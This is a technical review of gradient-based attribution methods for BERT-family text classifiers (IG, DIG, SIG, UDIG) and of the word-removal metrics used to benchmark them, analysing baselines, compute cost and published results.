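Deng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a study room by the formula $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9, because it counts the full interaction for each object. IG divides the interaction equally in this case, so the book gets 3.67 and the others 0.67 each, which adds up to 5. They hold that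 a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once, as IG does.

One can work out from this how far SIG's total will be from the true change. An interaction among $|S|$ words enters the sum $|S|$ times instead of once, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)\big] = F(x) - F(x') + \sum_{|S| \ge 2} (|S| - 1)\, J(S) ,$$

where $x'$ is the sentence with every word masked. The last term is what SIG's Delta measures once the integral is accurate. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard reports a Delta of 4.82 with 50 steps and 4.93 with 10, compared with 0.304 for IG with 50 steps. Five times as many steps hardly reduce it, as one would expect of a quantity that reflects interactions between words and not numerical error. If the average keeps the signs, the positive value means that double counting outweighs redundancy in these sentences. If it is an average of absolute values, it shows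 only that the interactions are strong.

Delta therefore can't be used to decide how many steps SIG needs, although the SIG code returns it labeled as an approximation error. A proper check would compare each word's total with $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$. But that requires running the model on each masked sentence, and the resulting differences are already the exact word scores.

The problem of redundancy is well known in other fields. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example from finance in which leaving out one feature at a time assigns zero to every feature. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams of AI agents in which each agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work, so every agent scores zero. For text, Madsen, Reddy and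 Chandar note that masking one token can make another more important, and that scoring tokens one at a time misses this effect. They test an alternative that searches for the best order in which to mask the tokens.

Enguehard lists what he calls sensitivity among SIG's virtues. A word scores zero if replacing it with the baseline leaves the output unchanged. This can happen to an uninformative word like "the", but also to "superb" if "flawless" beside it is enough to keep the output the same.

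SIG also brings back a form of saturation because, unlike IG, it starts with all but one word already in place. In the "good film" example, "good" alone is enough to saturate the model, so "film" has a gradient of zero along its entire path and scores 0 instead of 0.25.

Normalisation makes this problem worse in such sentences. For $a + b - ab$, it would divide zero by zero. In a real model, the scores for a highly redundant review would be small but nonzero, and dividing by their norm would scale them up to the same size as the scores for any other text. The reader would see a clear ranking, with no sign that removing any single word would leave the prediction unchanged.

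Word pieces are at the other extreme, since they often mean something only together. In one of the paper's examples, "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", the model receives the last word as "gr", "ea" and "siest". IG and SIG both place "junk" among the top tokens, but IG also includes "gr", while SIG includes "ea". When one piece is masked, the other two may or may not still suggest the word, so this difference is probably weak evidence of how much "greasiest" matters as a whole. Masking all its pieces together would measure its effect directly.

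SIG's scores do have one advantage over IG's in the table, because they distinguish a model that needs both words from a model that needs only one, while IG gives the two models identical scores. Which behaviour is preferable depends on the question. Occlusion measures whether the prediction would change without a given word, and removing a redundant word would not change it.

### Symmetry between equal words

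As explained earlier, Enguehard's two-word counterexample to symmetry fails, because masking either word gives the same output.

The argument extends to sentences of any length. Suppose that words $i$ and $k$ are identical and that swapping their positions never changes the output. Swapping them turns the sentence with $i$ masked into the sentence with $k$ masked, so $F(\bar{x}^i) = F(\bar{x}^k)$ and both words get the same score. The swap also maps the intermediate points for one word to those for the other, so matching entries have equal scores too. SIG therefore preserves symmetry between whole words, but it doesn't guarantee that their scores add up to the correct total.

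### The cost of the extra steps

IG needs $m$ steps for the whole sentence, but SIG needs $m$ steps for each of the $N$ words. At each step, the backward pass produces gradients for the whole sentence, but the SIG code keeps only those for one word. Occlusion needs one forward pass for the intact sentence and one for each masked version, with no backward passes. For a sentence of 25 tokens, the counts are as follows.

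| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step IG | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 26 | 0 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| SIG, 10 steps | 250 | 250 |
| SIG, 50 steps | 1,250 | 1,250 |

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) says occlusion takes a lot of computation because it needs a forward pass for every word. SIG with 50 steps needs 50 times as many forward passes, plus the backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes no more computation than a forward pass, SIG takes nearly 100 times as much as occlusion, whose word scores it approximates.

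Researchers who study the internal components of language models use the same relation in the opposite direction. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) estimates how the output changes when one internal feature is replaced. Computing the change exactly takes one forward pass per feature, which is too much when there are many features, so the paper averages gradients over 10 interpolated points, which keeps the number of passes the same for any number of features. Interpolation makes sense there because it replaces many forward passes with a few gradients, whereas in SIG it replaces one forward pass per word with dozens of gradients.

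Enguehard acknowledges that SIG takes more computation than IG and tests whether it is worth it. SST2 sentences average about 25 words, so SIG with 10 steps takes about as much computation as IG with 250. He also ran IG with 10 times as many steps as the sentence has words, which matches SIG's computation exactly for each text. All these runs used BERT.

| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
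|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| IG | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| IG | 10 × N | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| SIG | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| SIG | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

With equal computation, SIG does better than IG on all three metrics. Extra steps barely improve IG, so SIG's lead can't come from a more accurate sum. The comparison covers only one model on one dataset, and the paper reports no error margins, but the gap is several times as large as the effect of giving IG five times the computation.

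SIG improves on every metric when the number of steps increases from 10 to 50, which brings it closer to occlusion. Occlusion itself would be the natural next comparison, and it needs 26 forward passes per sentence, but Enguehard doesn't include it. It would probably match SIG with 50 steps, partly because all three metrics also work by removing words.

With 16 processors and one Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics card, SIG took about an hour per model on SST2, or roughly two seconds per sentence. On 2,000 IMDB reviews, it took about two days for DistilBERT and five days for each of the other two models, or more than three and a half minutes per review for those two. The time rises steeply because a longer text needs more paths and makes every pass slower. Occlusion would finish the five-day job in a little over an hour, based on the count of passes above. Enguehard suggests running the steps in parallel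 and using fewer of them on long texts.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) timed SIG and IG on tweets of 2 to 14 tokens, with 300 steps each. SIG took 4.66 seconds per tweet and IG took 0.45. The ratio of about ten is close to the number of tokens in such a tweet. On their longer texts, they cut SIG to 50 steps to keep the running time manageable.

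### Use on models that generate text

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, but an autoregressive model such as GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. Enguehard suggests that SIG could also work for these models by scoring tokens in order, keeping the previous tokens fixed and masking any future ones. He doesn't test this, and his suggestion can be read in two ways.

If "future" means after the token the model is predicting, the masking has no effect, because GPT-2 can't use later tokens in a prediction. The method is then ordinary SIG applied to the prompt.

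If it means after the token being scored, the method changes completely. For a three-token prompt, with M for a masked token, the exact scores would be

$$F(x_1, M, M) - F(M, M, M), \quad F(x_1, x_2, M) - F(x_1, M, M), \quad F(x_1, x_2, x_3) - F(x_1, x_2, M) .$$

Each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, so the scores add up to the full change. However, the scores depend on the order of the words. They become 0 and 1 for $ab$, and 1 and 0 for $a + b - ab$, the same as on the path that moves first $a$ and then $b$.

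Both readings require a replacement for the missing token, and GPT-2 has no [MASK]. Enguehard recommends a padding token for such models. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, object that autoregressive models never learn to treat padding or a zero vector as the absence of information. This is a more serious problem for SIG than strange points along the path, because the output for the sentence with the replacement token is one of the two numbers used to calculate the word's score.

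## Results on sentiment and question-answering models

In the published benchmarks, the choice of token to represent a missing word affects the results more than the shape of the path. Sanyal and Ren started every path from [PAD] and found that DIG outperformed IG in almost every comparison. When Enguehard replaced [PAD] with [MASK], IG outperformed DIG, and most of SIG's lead over IG disappeared.

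### The 2021 comparison, metric by metric

Sanyal and Ren compared both versions of DIG, Greedy and MaxCount, with IG and three other gradient methods: gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT passes the differences in neuron activations between the input and the baseline back through the network. GradientSHAP averages gradients at randomly chosen points between the input and the baseline. Sanyal and Ren write that DIG beat these methods on all the metrics in eight of the nine settings, but their tables show this only for log-odds.

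| Settings out of nine in which | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy beats IG | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| MaxCount beats IG | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| The better version beats IG | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| The better version beats all four methods | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The last two rows favor DIG because they use its better version for each metric, chosen after the test scores are known. One of DIG's losses on comprehensiveness is nearly a tie (0.148 against 0.149 for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes). Its losses on sufficiency are more systematic. On BERT, plain gradient times input beats both versions of DIG on all three datasets.

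How much DIG improves on IG depends heavily on the model. For DistilBERT on IMDB, removing IG's top words leaves the predicted class with 64% of its original probability (geometric mean), and removing DIG's leaves it with 42%. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the corresponding figures are 69.2% and 67.5%. Aghababaei and colleagues, whose model is a RoBERTa, left DIG out of their tests because they saw no consistent improvement on RoBERTa in these results.

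Sanyal and Ren also varied the share of words they removed for DistilBERT on SST2. When they removed 5%, or about one word per sentence, IG and DIG had the same log-odds. DIG did better only when they removed more words, so IG picked the most important word about as well as DIG but ranked the next words less well.

### The exception, and what happened to it

DIG performed worse than IG in one setting, RoBERTa on IMDB. IG had a log-odds of −0.733, against −0.683 for DIG-Greedy and −0.470 for DIG-MaxCount, and it also did better on the other two metrics. Yet both versions of DIG stayed about a third closer to real words than IG did.

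Enguehard later repeated the [PAD] experiments, and DIG again beat IG on log-odds in eight out of nine comparisons, but the exception was different. DIG now won for RoBERTa on IMDB (−0.626 to −0.499) and lost narrowly for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (−0.346 to −0.360).

Most of the change on IMDB came from IG, whose comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.169 between the two papers. Both papers used random samples of 2,000 reviews. If comprehensiveness varies between reviews with a standard deviation of about 0.4, two such samples should differ by only about 0.013, so sampling alone probably can't explain the fall. The code, the model version or the handling of long reviews probably differed too. On SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, by contrast, the two papers' log-odds for IG agree to within 0.012 in all six settings. The IMDB results are therefore less reliable than their three decimal places suggest.

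### The human ranking

Sanyal and Ren also asked people to judge the explanations. They took 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from SST2, classified by DistilBERT, and 50 from Rotten Tomatoes, classified by BERT. The annotators saw each sentence's predicted label and three sets of word highlights, from IG, GradientSHAP and whichever version of DIG had done better on that dataset. They ranked the sets by how well each justified the prediction.

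DIG had a significantly better mean rank than IG on both datasets (p < 0.001 on SST2 and p < 0.0001 on Rotten Tomatoes). Sanyal and Ren conclude that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy. The rankings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful, since the annotators couldn't tell whether the model had used the highlighted words. Both settings were among those where DIG had beaten IG on the automated metrics, and neither used RoBERTa.

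The appendix has a set of ten example sentences that is less favourable to DIG. The authors judge DIG's highlights more plausible in seven and IG's in three. One of those three is "the issue of faith is not explored very deeply", which the model classifies as negative. The authors advise readers to treat such examples as a sanity check and to compare methods with metrics and human evaluations.

### Anchors chosen at random

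Sanyal and Ren tested whether DIG's gains come from its careful search for nearby words by comparing it on DistilBERT with two random versions. RandomNeighbor uses a random one of the word's nearest neighbours as the anchor, and RandomAnchor uses a random word from the vocabulary. Both keep the altering step, Monotonize. Their log-odds are averages over five runs.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
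|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.950 | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| RandomAnchor | −1.217 ± 0.024 | −0.834 ± 0.021 | −0.474 ± 0.003 |
| RandomNeighbor | −1.247 ± 0.013 | −0.854 ± 0.015 | −0.460 ± 0.010 |
| DIG, better version | −1.259 | −0.878 | −0.501 |

Choosing anchors from anywhere in the vocabulary gives 86% of DIG's gain over IG on SST2, 90% on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Restricting the choice to neighbours increases the gain slightly on SST2 and IMDB but reduces it slightly on Rotten Tomatoes.

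Sanyal and Ren say that their search rules are "indeed helpful", but the bottom row shows the better of the two rules for each dataset. The other rule always did worse than at least one of the random versions. On SST2, Greedy scored −1.222, behind RandomNeighbor. On IMDB, MaxCount scored −0.795, behind both random versions, and on Rotten Tomatoes it scored −0.467, behind RandomAnchor. A user who had to choose one rule in advance could have done about as well by picking words at random.

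Sanyal and Ren take RandomAnchor's success as a sign that points close to words improve the explanation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Monotonize may move a random anchor far from any word. If the values of the word, the baseline and the anchor in each entry are independent draws from one distribution, the anchor's value lies between the other two a third of the time, so Monotonize replaces about two thirds of the anchor's entries in the first step. The result is mostly the original word with some entries pushed towards the baseline, and they give no WAE for it.

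The experiments lack a control path that uses no words and moves each entry from its baseline value to its final value in random monotone steps. If that path matched RandomAnchor, the gain over IG would come from the uneven movement of the entries or the location of the points, not from the vocabulary.

### Closeness to words as a predictor

As a second check on the same idea, Sanyal and Ren calculated the correlation between WAE and log-odds for each setting. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation supports their argument. For DistilBERT it was 1.00 on SST2, 0.98 on IMDB and 0.21 on Rotten Tomatoes. For BERT it was 0.42, 0.51 and 0.23, and for RoBERTa 0.00, −0.68 and 0.22. The average is 0.32. They call the relation weak and decline to infer a cause.

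Even "weak" may be too strong a description, because each correlation is computed from only three points (IG, Greedy and MaxCount). With three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, the correlation exceeds 0.71 in absolute value half the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it would have to exceed 0.997. One of the nine correlations also seems to be a mistake. The WAE and log-odds printed for RoBERTa on SST2 give a correlation of 0.72, not 0.00, which would raise the average to 0.40. The other eight agree with the printed scores to within 0.01.

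DIG's MaxCount version stays closer to real words than its Greedy version in all nine settings, but it has the better log-odds in only two, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST2. So although leaving the straight line usually helped with the [PAD] baseline, getting still closer to real words usually brought no further improvement.

### What changed with [MASK]

Enguehard ran IG, DIG and SIG from both baselines. For DistilBERT on SST2, the log-odds with [PAD] were −0.954 for IG, −1.222 for DIG and −1.993 for SIG, so each new path appeared to improve on the last. With [MASK] they were −1.96, −1.69 and −2.02, so IG did better than DIG and almost as well as SIG.

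Comprehensiveness is the safer metric for comparing the two halves of his experiment, because the filler in the log-odds metric probably changed along with the baseline.

| Setting | IG, [PAD] | DIG, [PAD] | SIG, [PAD] | IG, [MASK] | DIG, [MASK] | SIG, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
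| SST2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.585 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.291 | 0.441 | 0.186 | 0.404 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.318 | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.361 |
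| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.269 | 0.413 |

With [PAD] as the baseline, bending the path raises the average from 0.194 to 0.245. Keeping the path straight and switching the baseline to [MASK] raises it to 0.386, a gain nearly four times as large, without searching for anchors or adding computation.

With [MASK] as the baseline, IG beats DIG on log-odds and comprehensiveness in all nine settings and on sufficiency in eight. Enguehard concludes that this undermines Sanyal and Ren's intuition about the discrete nature of word embeddings. The result does undermine the practical case for DIG, whose earlier advantage now seems to come from partly compensating for an unsuitable baseline. It is weaker evidence about the intuition itself, because DIG's own interpolation points are altered words, and nobody has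 yet compared the straight line with a path through unaltered words.

It is unclear why [MASK] helps IG so much more than DIG. One possible reason is that DIG's path has a long step at the baseline end. If the useful gradients lie partway between [MASK] and the words, IG samples that stretch evenly, while DIG mostly skips it. Enguehard also used only the Greedy rule and 30 points for DIG, and he reports no Delta for DIG with [MASK]. But a coarse sum probably doesn't explain the difference, since changes in Delta barely affected the scores in the earlier experiments.

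### How far SIG is ahead

SIG beats DIG in every setting, on every metric and with both baselines. It also beats IG in all 27 comparisons with the [PAD] baseline, usually by a wide margin. With [MASK], it beats IG in eight of nine comparisons on log-odds, seven on comprehensiveness and eight on sufficiency, and its average lead on comprehensiveness drops to 0.027, from 0.199 with [PAD].

Most of SIG's remaining advantage comes from BERT, where it leads by 0.047 to 0.083. On DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the differences range from 0.035 in SIG's favour to 0.037 in IG's. Some of SIG's wins on log-odds are also tiny, such as −1.37 against −1.35 for RoBERTa on IMDB, and IG is slightly ahead for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, −0.540 to −0.533. Without error margins, we can't tell which of these small differences are real. SIG's advantage on sufficiency is more consistent. For BERT on IMDB, for example,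 it scores 0.124 against IG's 0.224.

Enguehard takes SIG's results as support for his view that changing all the words at once distorts the sentence and therefore the explanation. That is hard to defend as a general claim, because in the [MASK] columns IG still changes all the words at once and comes within 0.027 of SIG on average.

He also describes SIG as robust because it performs similarly with either token, which is true on average but not in every setting. Switching to [MASK] raises SIG's comprehensiveness from 0.291 to 0.404 for RoBERTa on IMDB, but lowers it from 0.378 to 0.331 for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. This is expected if SIG's word scores are occlusion scores, because changing the token then changes the masked sentence.

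[MASK] is not the best baseline for every model either. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines for IG on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how much a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Their texts included sentences from IMDB reviews. Zeros, [PAD] and the average embedding performed about equally well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while [MASK] was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin. This may be partly because BERTAgent outputs a rating instead of a class probability.

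They then ran both IG and SIG from the zero baseline, one of the best baselines for IG on this model. SIG did no better than IG, except on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. On all but the shortest texts, SIG used only 50 steps while IG used 300, but 50 steps had been enough for SIG to beat IG on BERT. The two studies' results are consistent if SIG greatly outperforms IG mainly when IG's baseline suits the model badly.

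### SIG against methods that remove several words

Neither the DIG paper nor the SIG paper compared its method with one that removes several words at a time. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison while testing a type of language model designed to be easier to explain. It applied SIG to ordinary versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews, classifying the topic of news articles and detecting hate speech.

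Two competing methods estimate a word's effect in many different contexts. Shapley value sampling applies the Shapley–Shubik method with [MASK] as the baseline, but averages over a random sample of the possible orders instead of all of them. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The scores below are for IMDB, in percentage points. They are averaged over cuts from 10% to 90% of the tokens, so they aren't comparable with those at the 20% cut.

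| Comprehensiveness on IMDB | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 18.3 | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| SIG | 29.3 | 47.2 | 38.1 |
| LIME | 51.5 | 58.6 | 21.1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 58.3 | 63.3 | 43.3 |

On comprehensiveness, SIG beat gradient times input and lost to Shapley value sampling in all nine settings, which covered three tasks and three models. It beat LIME in five settings and lost in four. The large gap on BERT is consistent with the weakness that SIG shares with occlusion, since long reviews usually contain redundant words. Shapley value sampling also measures a word's effect when its substitutes are masked.

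Wang and colleagues also used a test that removes no words. They joined texts from two different classes and measured what share of the positive attribution for each class fell on the text from that class. An even spread would score 50%. For BERT on IMDB, SIG scored 59% and Shapley value sampling scored 71%.

The better scores didn't take longer to compute. On 100 IMDB reviews with BERT, SIG took 67 seconds, Shapley value sampling 37 and LIME 7. The choice of baseline may have put SIG at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues ran SIG's published code with its default settings, which use a baseline of zeros. If they didn't override this, SIG started from a token that BERT had never seen, while its competitors used [MASK]. They also didn't test IG, so the results don't show whether SIG or IG is better.

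### UDIG and the change of baseline

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports better scores for UDIG than for IG and DIG on almost every metric. Sinha Roy and Kundu tested DistilBERT and BERT on the three sentiment datasets, using about 650 reviews from IMDB. UDIG beat IG and DIG on log-odds in all six model-dataset pairs. It had the best comprehensiveness in five and tied with DIG in the sixth. IG had better sufficiency scores for both models on Rotten Tomatoes.

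However, UDIG changes the path and also replaces the [PAD] baseline with [MASK]. On SST2, the IG scores are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], on all three metrics and for both models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new path from that of the new token. Enguehard's results for DIG with [MASK] help to separate the two effects, and the last column of this table of comprehensiveness scores comes from his experiments.

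| Setting | IG | DIG | UDIG, [MASK] | DIG, [MASK] (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 | 0.384 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 0.304 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.207 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.293 |

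UDIG and DIG with [MASK] score within 0.013 of each other except on IMDB, where the samples differ. The new token alone could therefore explain most of UDIG's improvement on this metric, with the evenly spaced search adding little. The path may matter more for log-odds on BERT with SST2, where UDIG scores −1.024 and Enguehard's DIG scores −0.777.

Plain IG, which follows a straight line, does better still when its baseline is [MASK]. For DistilBERT on SST2, Enguehard reports a log-odds of −1.96 for it, against −1.653 for UDIG. It beats UDIG on log-odds in five of the six settings (all but BERT on SST2) and on comprehensiveness in all six. The two sets of results come from separate studies, which may use different fillers in the log-odds metric. But their SST2 results for IG with [PAD] are almost the same (−0.950 and −0.954 for DistilBERT), so the two set-ups can't be very different there.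 Running IG with [MASK] in UDIG's own code would settle the matter with little effort.

The same study was also the second to repeat the original comparison between DIG and IG, and its results were less favourable to DIG. Sinha Roy and Kundu found DIG ahead of IG on log-odds in only four of the six settings. For DistilBERT on IMDB, Sanyal and Ren had found DIG's log-odds almost twice as strong as IG's, but here the two methods scored nearly the same (−0.566 and −0.569).

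For question answering, Sinha Roy and Kundu used 950 question–passage pairs from SQuAD. They scored the attributions for the start and end of the answer separately. They masked the top 50% of tokens instead of 20%, but never masked the token that separates the question from the passage.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, start | Comprehensiveness, end | Sufficiency, start | Sufficiency, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
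| IG | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.472 | 0.491 |
| DIG | 0.724 | 0.735 | 0.523 | 0.531 |
| UDIG | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.446 | 0.468 |

UDIG is best on all four measures, though its lead over IG on comprehensiveness is only 0.010 and 0.013. Hiding 50% of the text probably narrows the differences, because it is likely to destroy the answer under almost any ranking. DIG is last on all four, so its advantage over IG with [PAD] on sentiment did not carry over to this task. Enguehard didn't test question answering, so there is no SQuAD score for IG with [MASK] to compare with UDIG's.

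## Whether word-removal metrics can rank these methods

Nearly every result in these comparisons depends on log-odds, comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which measure how the prediction changes when words are removed from a text. SIG scores words in almost the same way, because a word's exact score is the change in output when [MASK] replaces that word alone. Some of SIG's success on these metrics may therefore come from this similarity.

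### How far SIG and the metrics overlap

The overlap is complete when a metric removes a single word. Suppose that comprehensiveness replaces the top word with [MASK], and that SIG explains the probability of the predicted class. The comprehensiveness for word $i$ is then $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$, which is also the word's SIG score. No other method can do better than SIG here, however well it describes the model. The same word also gives the best log-odds, because logarithms preserve the order of the probabilities. A 20% cut removes a single word from texts of about five words.

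Longer texts lose several words at once, and the words may interact. Let $s_i$ and $s_k$ be the SIG scores of two words before normalisation, and $\bar{x}^{ik}$ the text with both masked. Let $I_{ik}$ be the interaction between the two words, calculated as in the section on SIG but with the rest of the text in place. Masking both words then lowers the output by

$$F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{ik}) = s_i + s_k - I_{ik}.$$

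If no words interact, $I_{ik}$ is zero for every pair and SIG's top words are again the best possible choice. For redundant words $I_{ik}$ is negative, so their SIG scores understate how much the pair matters. Here is an invented example in which the metric removes two words from a ten-word review.

| Masked words | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | – |
| "tender" | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| "script" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
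| "flawless" | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "superb" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "tender" and "script" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "flawless" and "superb" | 0.35 | 0.60 |

SIG ranks "tender" and "script" highest and gets a comprehensiveness of 0.11. A method that ranked "flawless" and "superb" highest would get 0.60. Shapley value sampling can find such pairs, which may be why it beat SIG on this metric.

Sufficiency has less in common with SIG than comprehensiveness does, since it keeps only the top words, while SIG removes one word and keeps the rest. If the overlap explained SIG's lead over IG, the lead should be smaller on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness. In Enguehard's [MASK] experiments, averaged over the nine settings, the lead is larger on sufficiency, at about 0.04 (0.165 for SIG and 0.205 for IG), compared with 0.027 on comprehensiveness. So the overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

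### What takes the place of a removed word

The overlap is exact only if the metric and SIG use the same replacement. Sanyal and Ren replace words with padding for log-odds but delete them for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Enguehard's log-odds probably uses the baseline token as the replacement, and his comprehensiveness and sufficiency seem to delete words too. For gradient times input on DistilBERT, the two papers report the same comprehensiveness (0.112 on SST2 and 0.068 on Rotten Tomatoes) and sufficiency (0.375 and 0.315) to three decimals, even though one used [PAD] and the other [MASK].

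If so, SIG overlaps most with log-odds, since both replace words with [MASK]. Comprehensiveness deletes words, which matches no baseline, so such a match can't explain IG's large gain on that metric after its baseline changed from [PAD] to [MASK].

The released software lets the user choose how the metrics remove words. In time_interpret, the metrics and SIG both use zero as the default replacement, so a user who changes neither setting evaluates SIG with the same replacement that SIG itself uses. Another library for testing explanations, ferret, has a setting for whether comprehensiveness deletes words or replaces them with the mask token, so two papers can report different measurements under the same name.

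### Removed words as unfamiliar input

A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews has rarely or never seen a review with a fifth of its words missing. Many researchers have worried about this, and one common version of the objection is that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the text looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this version too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output.

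Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words. Replacing the word with [MASK] always produces the same input, a lone [MASK]. Every explanation would then depend on the model's output for an input that never appeared in the training data. Word-removal metrics have the same problem.

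To see how much the replacement matters, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SST2 and SNLI (where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy. They removed the same tokens for every replacement, so any differences come from the replacement alone. The best replacements were [MASK] and an attention mask, which makes the model ignore a token's position. For BERT on SST2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK]. For RoBERTa on SST2, it was up to 4.72 points lower when tokens were deleted than with the attention mask.

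The DIG and SIG comparisons use deletion for two of their three metrics and padding for many of their log-odds scores. This is a particular problem for DIG, because Sanyal and Ren keep its path near real words out of distrust for the model's gradients at unfamiliar inputs, but then judge the path by the model's outputs on texts with missing words. If the model is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, the test is too, and if it is reliable on them, there is much less reason to use DIG. The model could still give sensible outputs but poor gradients at the same input, or handle missing words but not blended embeddings, though neither paper tests this.

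### Scores that rise while the explanations stay the same

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that two models can behave the same on normal text and score very differently on these metrics. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a second model, trained to recognise whether an input is an original text, only the top-scored words, or a text without those words. The wrapper passes original texts to the classifier. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input is only the top-scored words, and 0 when those words are missing. The classifier's test-set predictions and the explanations stay the same.

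They removed the top 10% of tokens and measured comprehensiveness on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Explanation | Film reviews, plain | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, plain | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

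The wrapper reverses the ranking of LIME, IG and attention weights on the film reviews. With the wrapper, a method's score depends on how easily the second model can recognise texts that are missing the words the method selected. Randomly chosen words also score higher with the wrapper than any real method does without it.

The experiment shows that the methods can rank differently on two models that agree on every ordinary review. It doesn't show that the rankings in the DIG and SIG comparisons are wrong, because there all the methods explained the same classifiers, and nobody had tampered with them. The wrapper would be harder to use with SIG, which itself runs the model on masked sentences. SIG's explanations would stay the same only if they came from the classifier inside the wrapper, or if the wrapper misclassified sentences with one masked word as originals.

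A method can also score high without tampering. Hase and colleagues tried a random search, which draws sets of words, tests each on the metric and keeps the best. With up to about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, it beat IG on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all ten comparisons in their main results. SIG with 50 steps takes 2,500 passes for a 25-word sentence, and someone who only wanted a good score could use those passes to search for one directly.

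### Fluent replacements

Removed words can also be replaced with words that make sense. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, did this for Gemma-2b, a text-generating model that they used as a classifier. They hid the 10% of a text's tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and asked a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that the classifier would change its answer. If the answer didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to 50%. A method does well if the editor has to replace only a few words, since those words must have mattered to the prediction.

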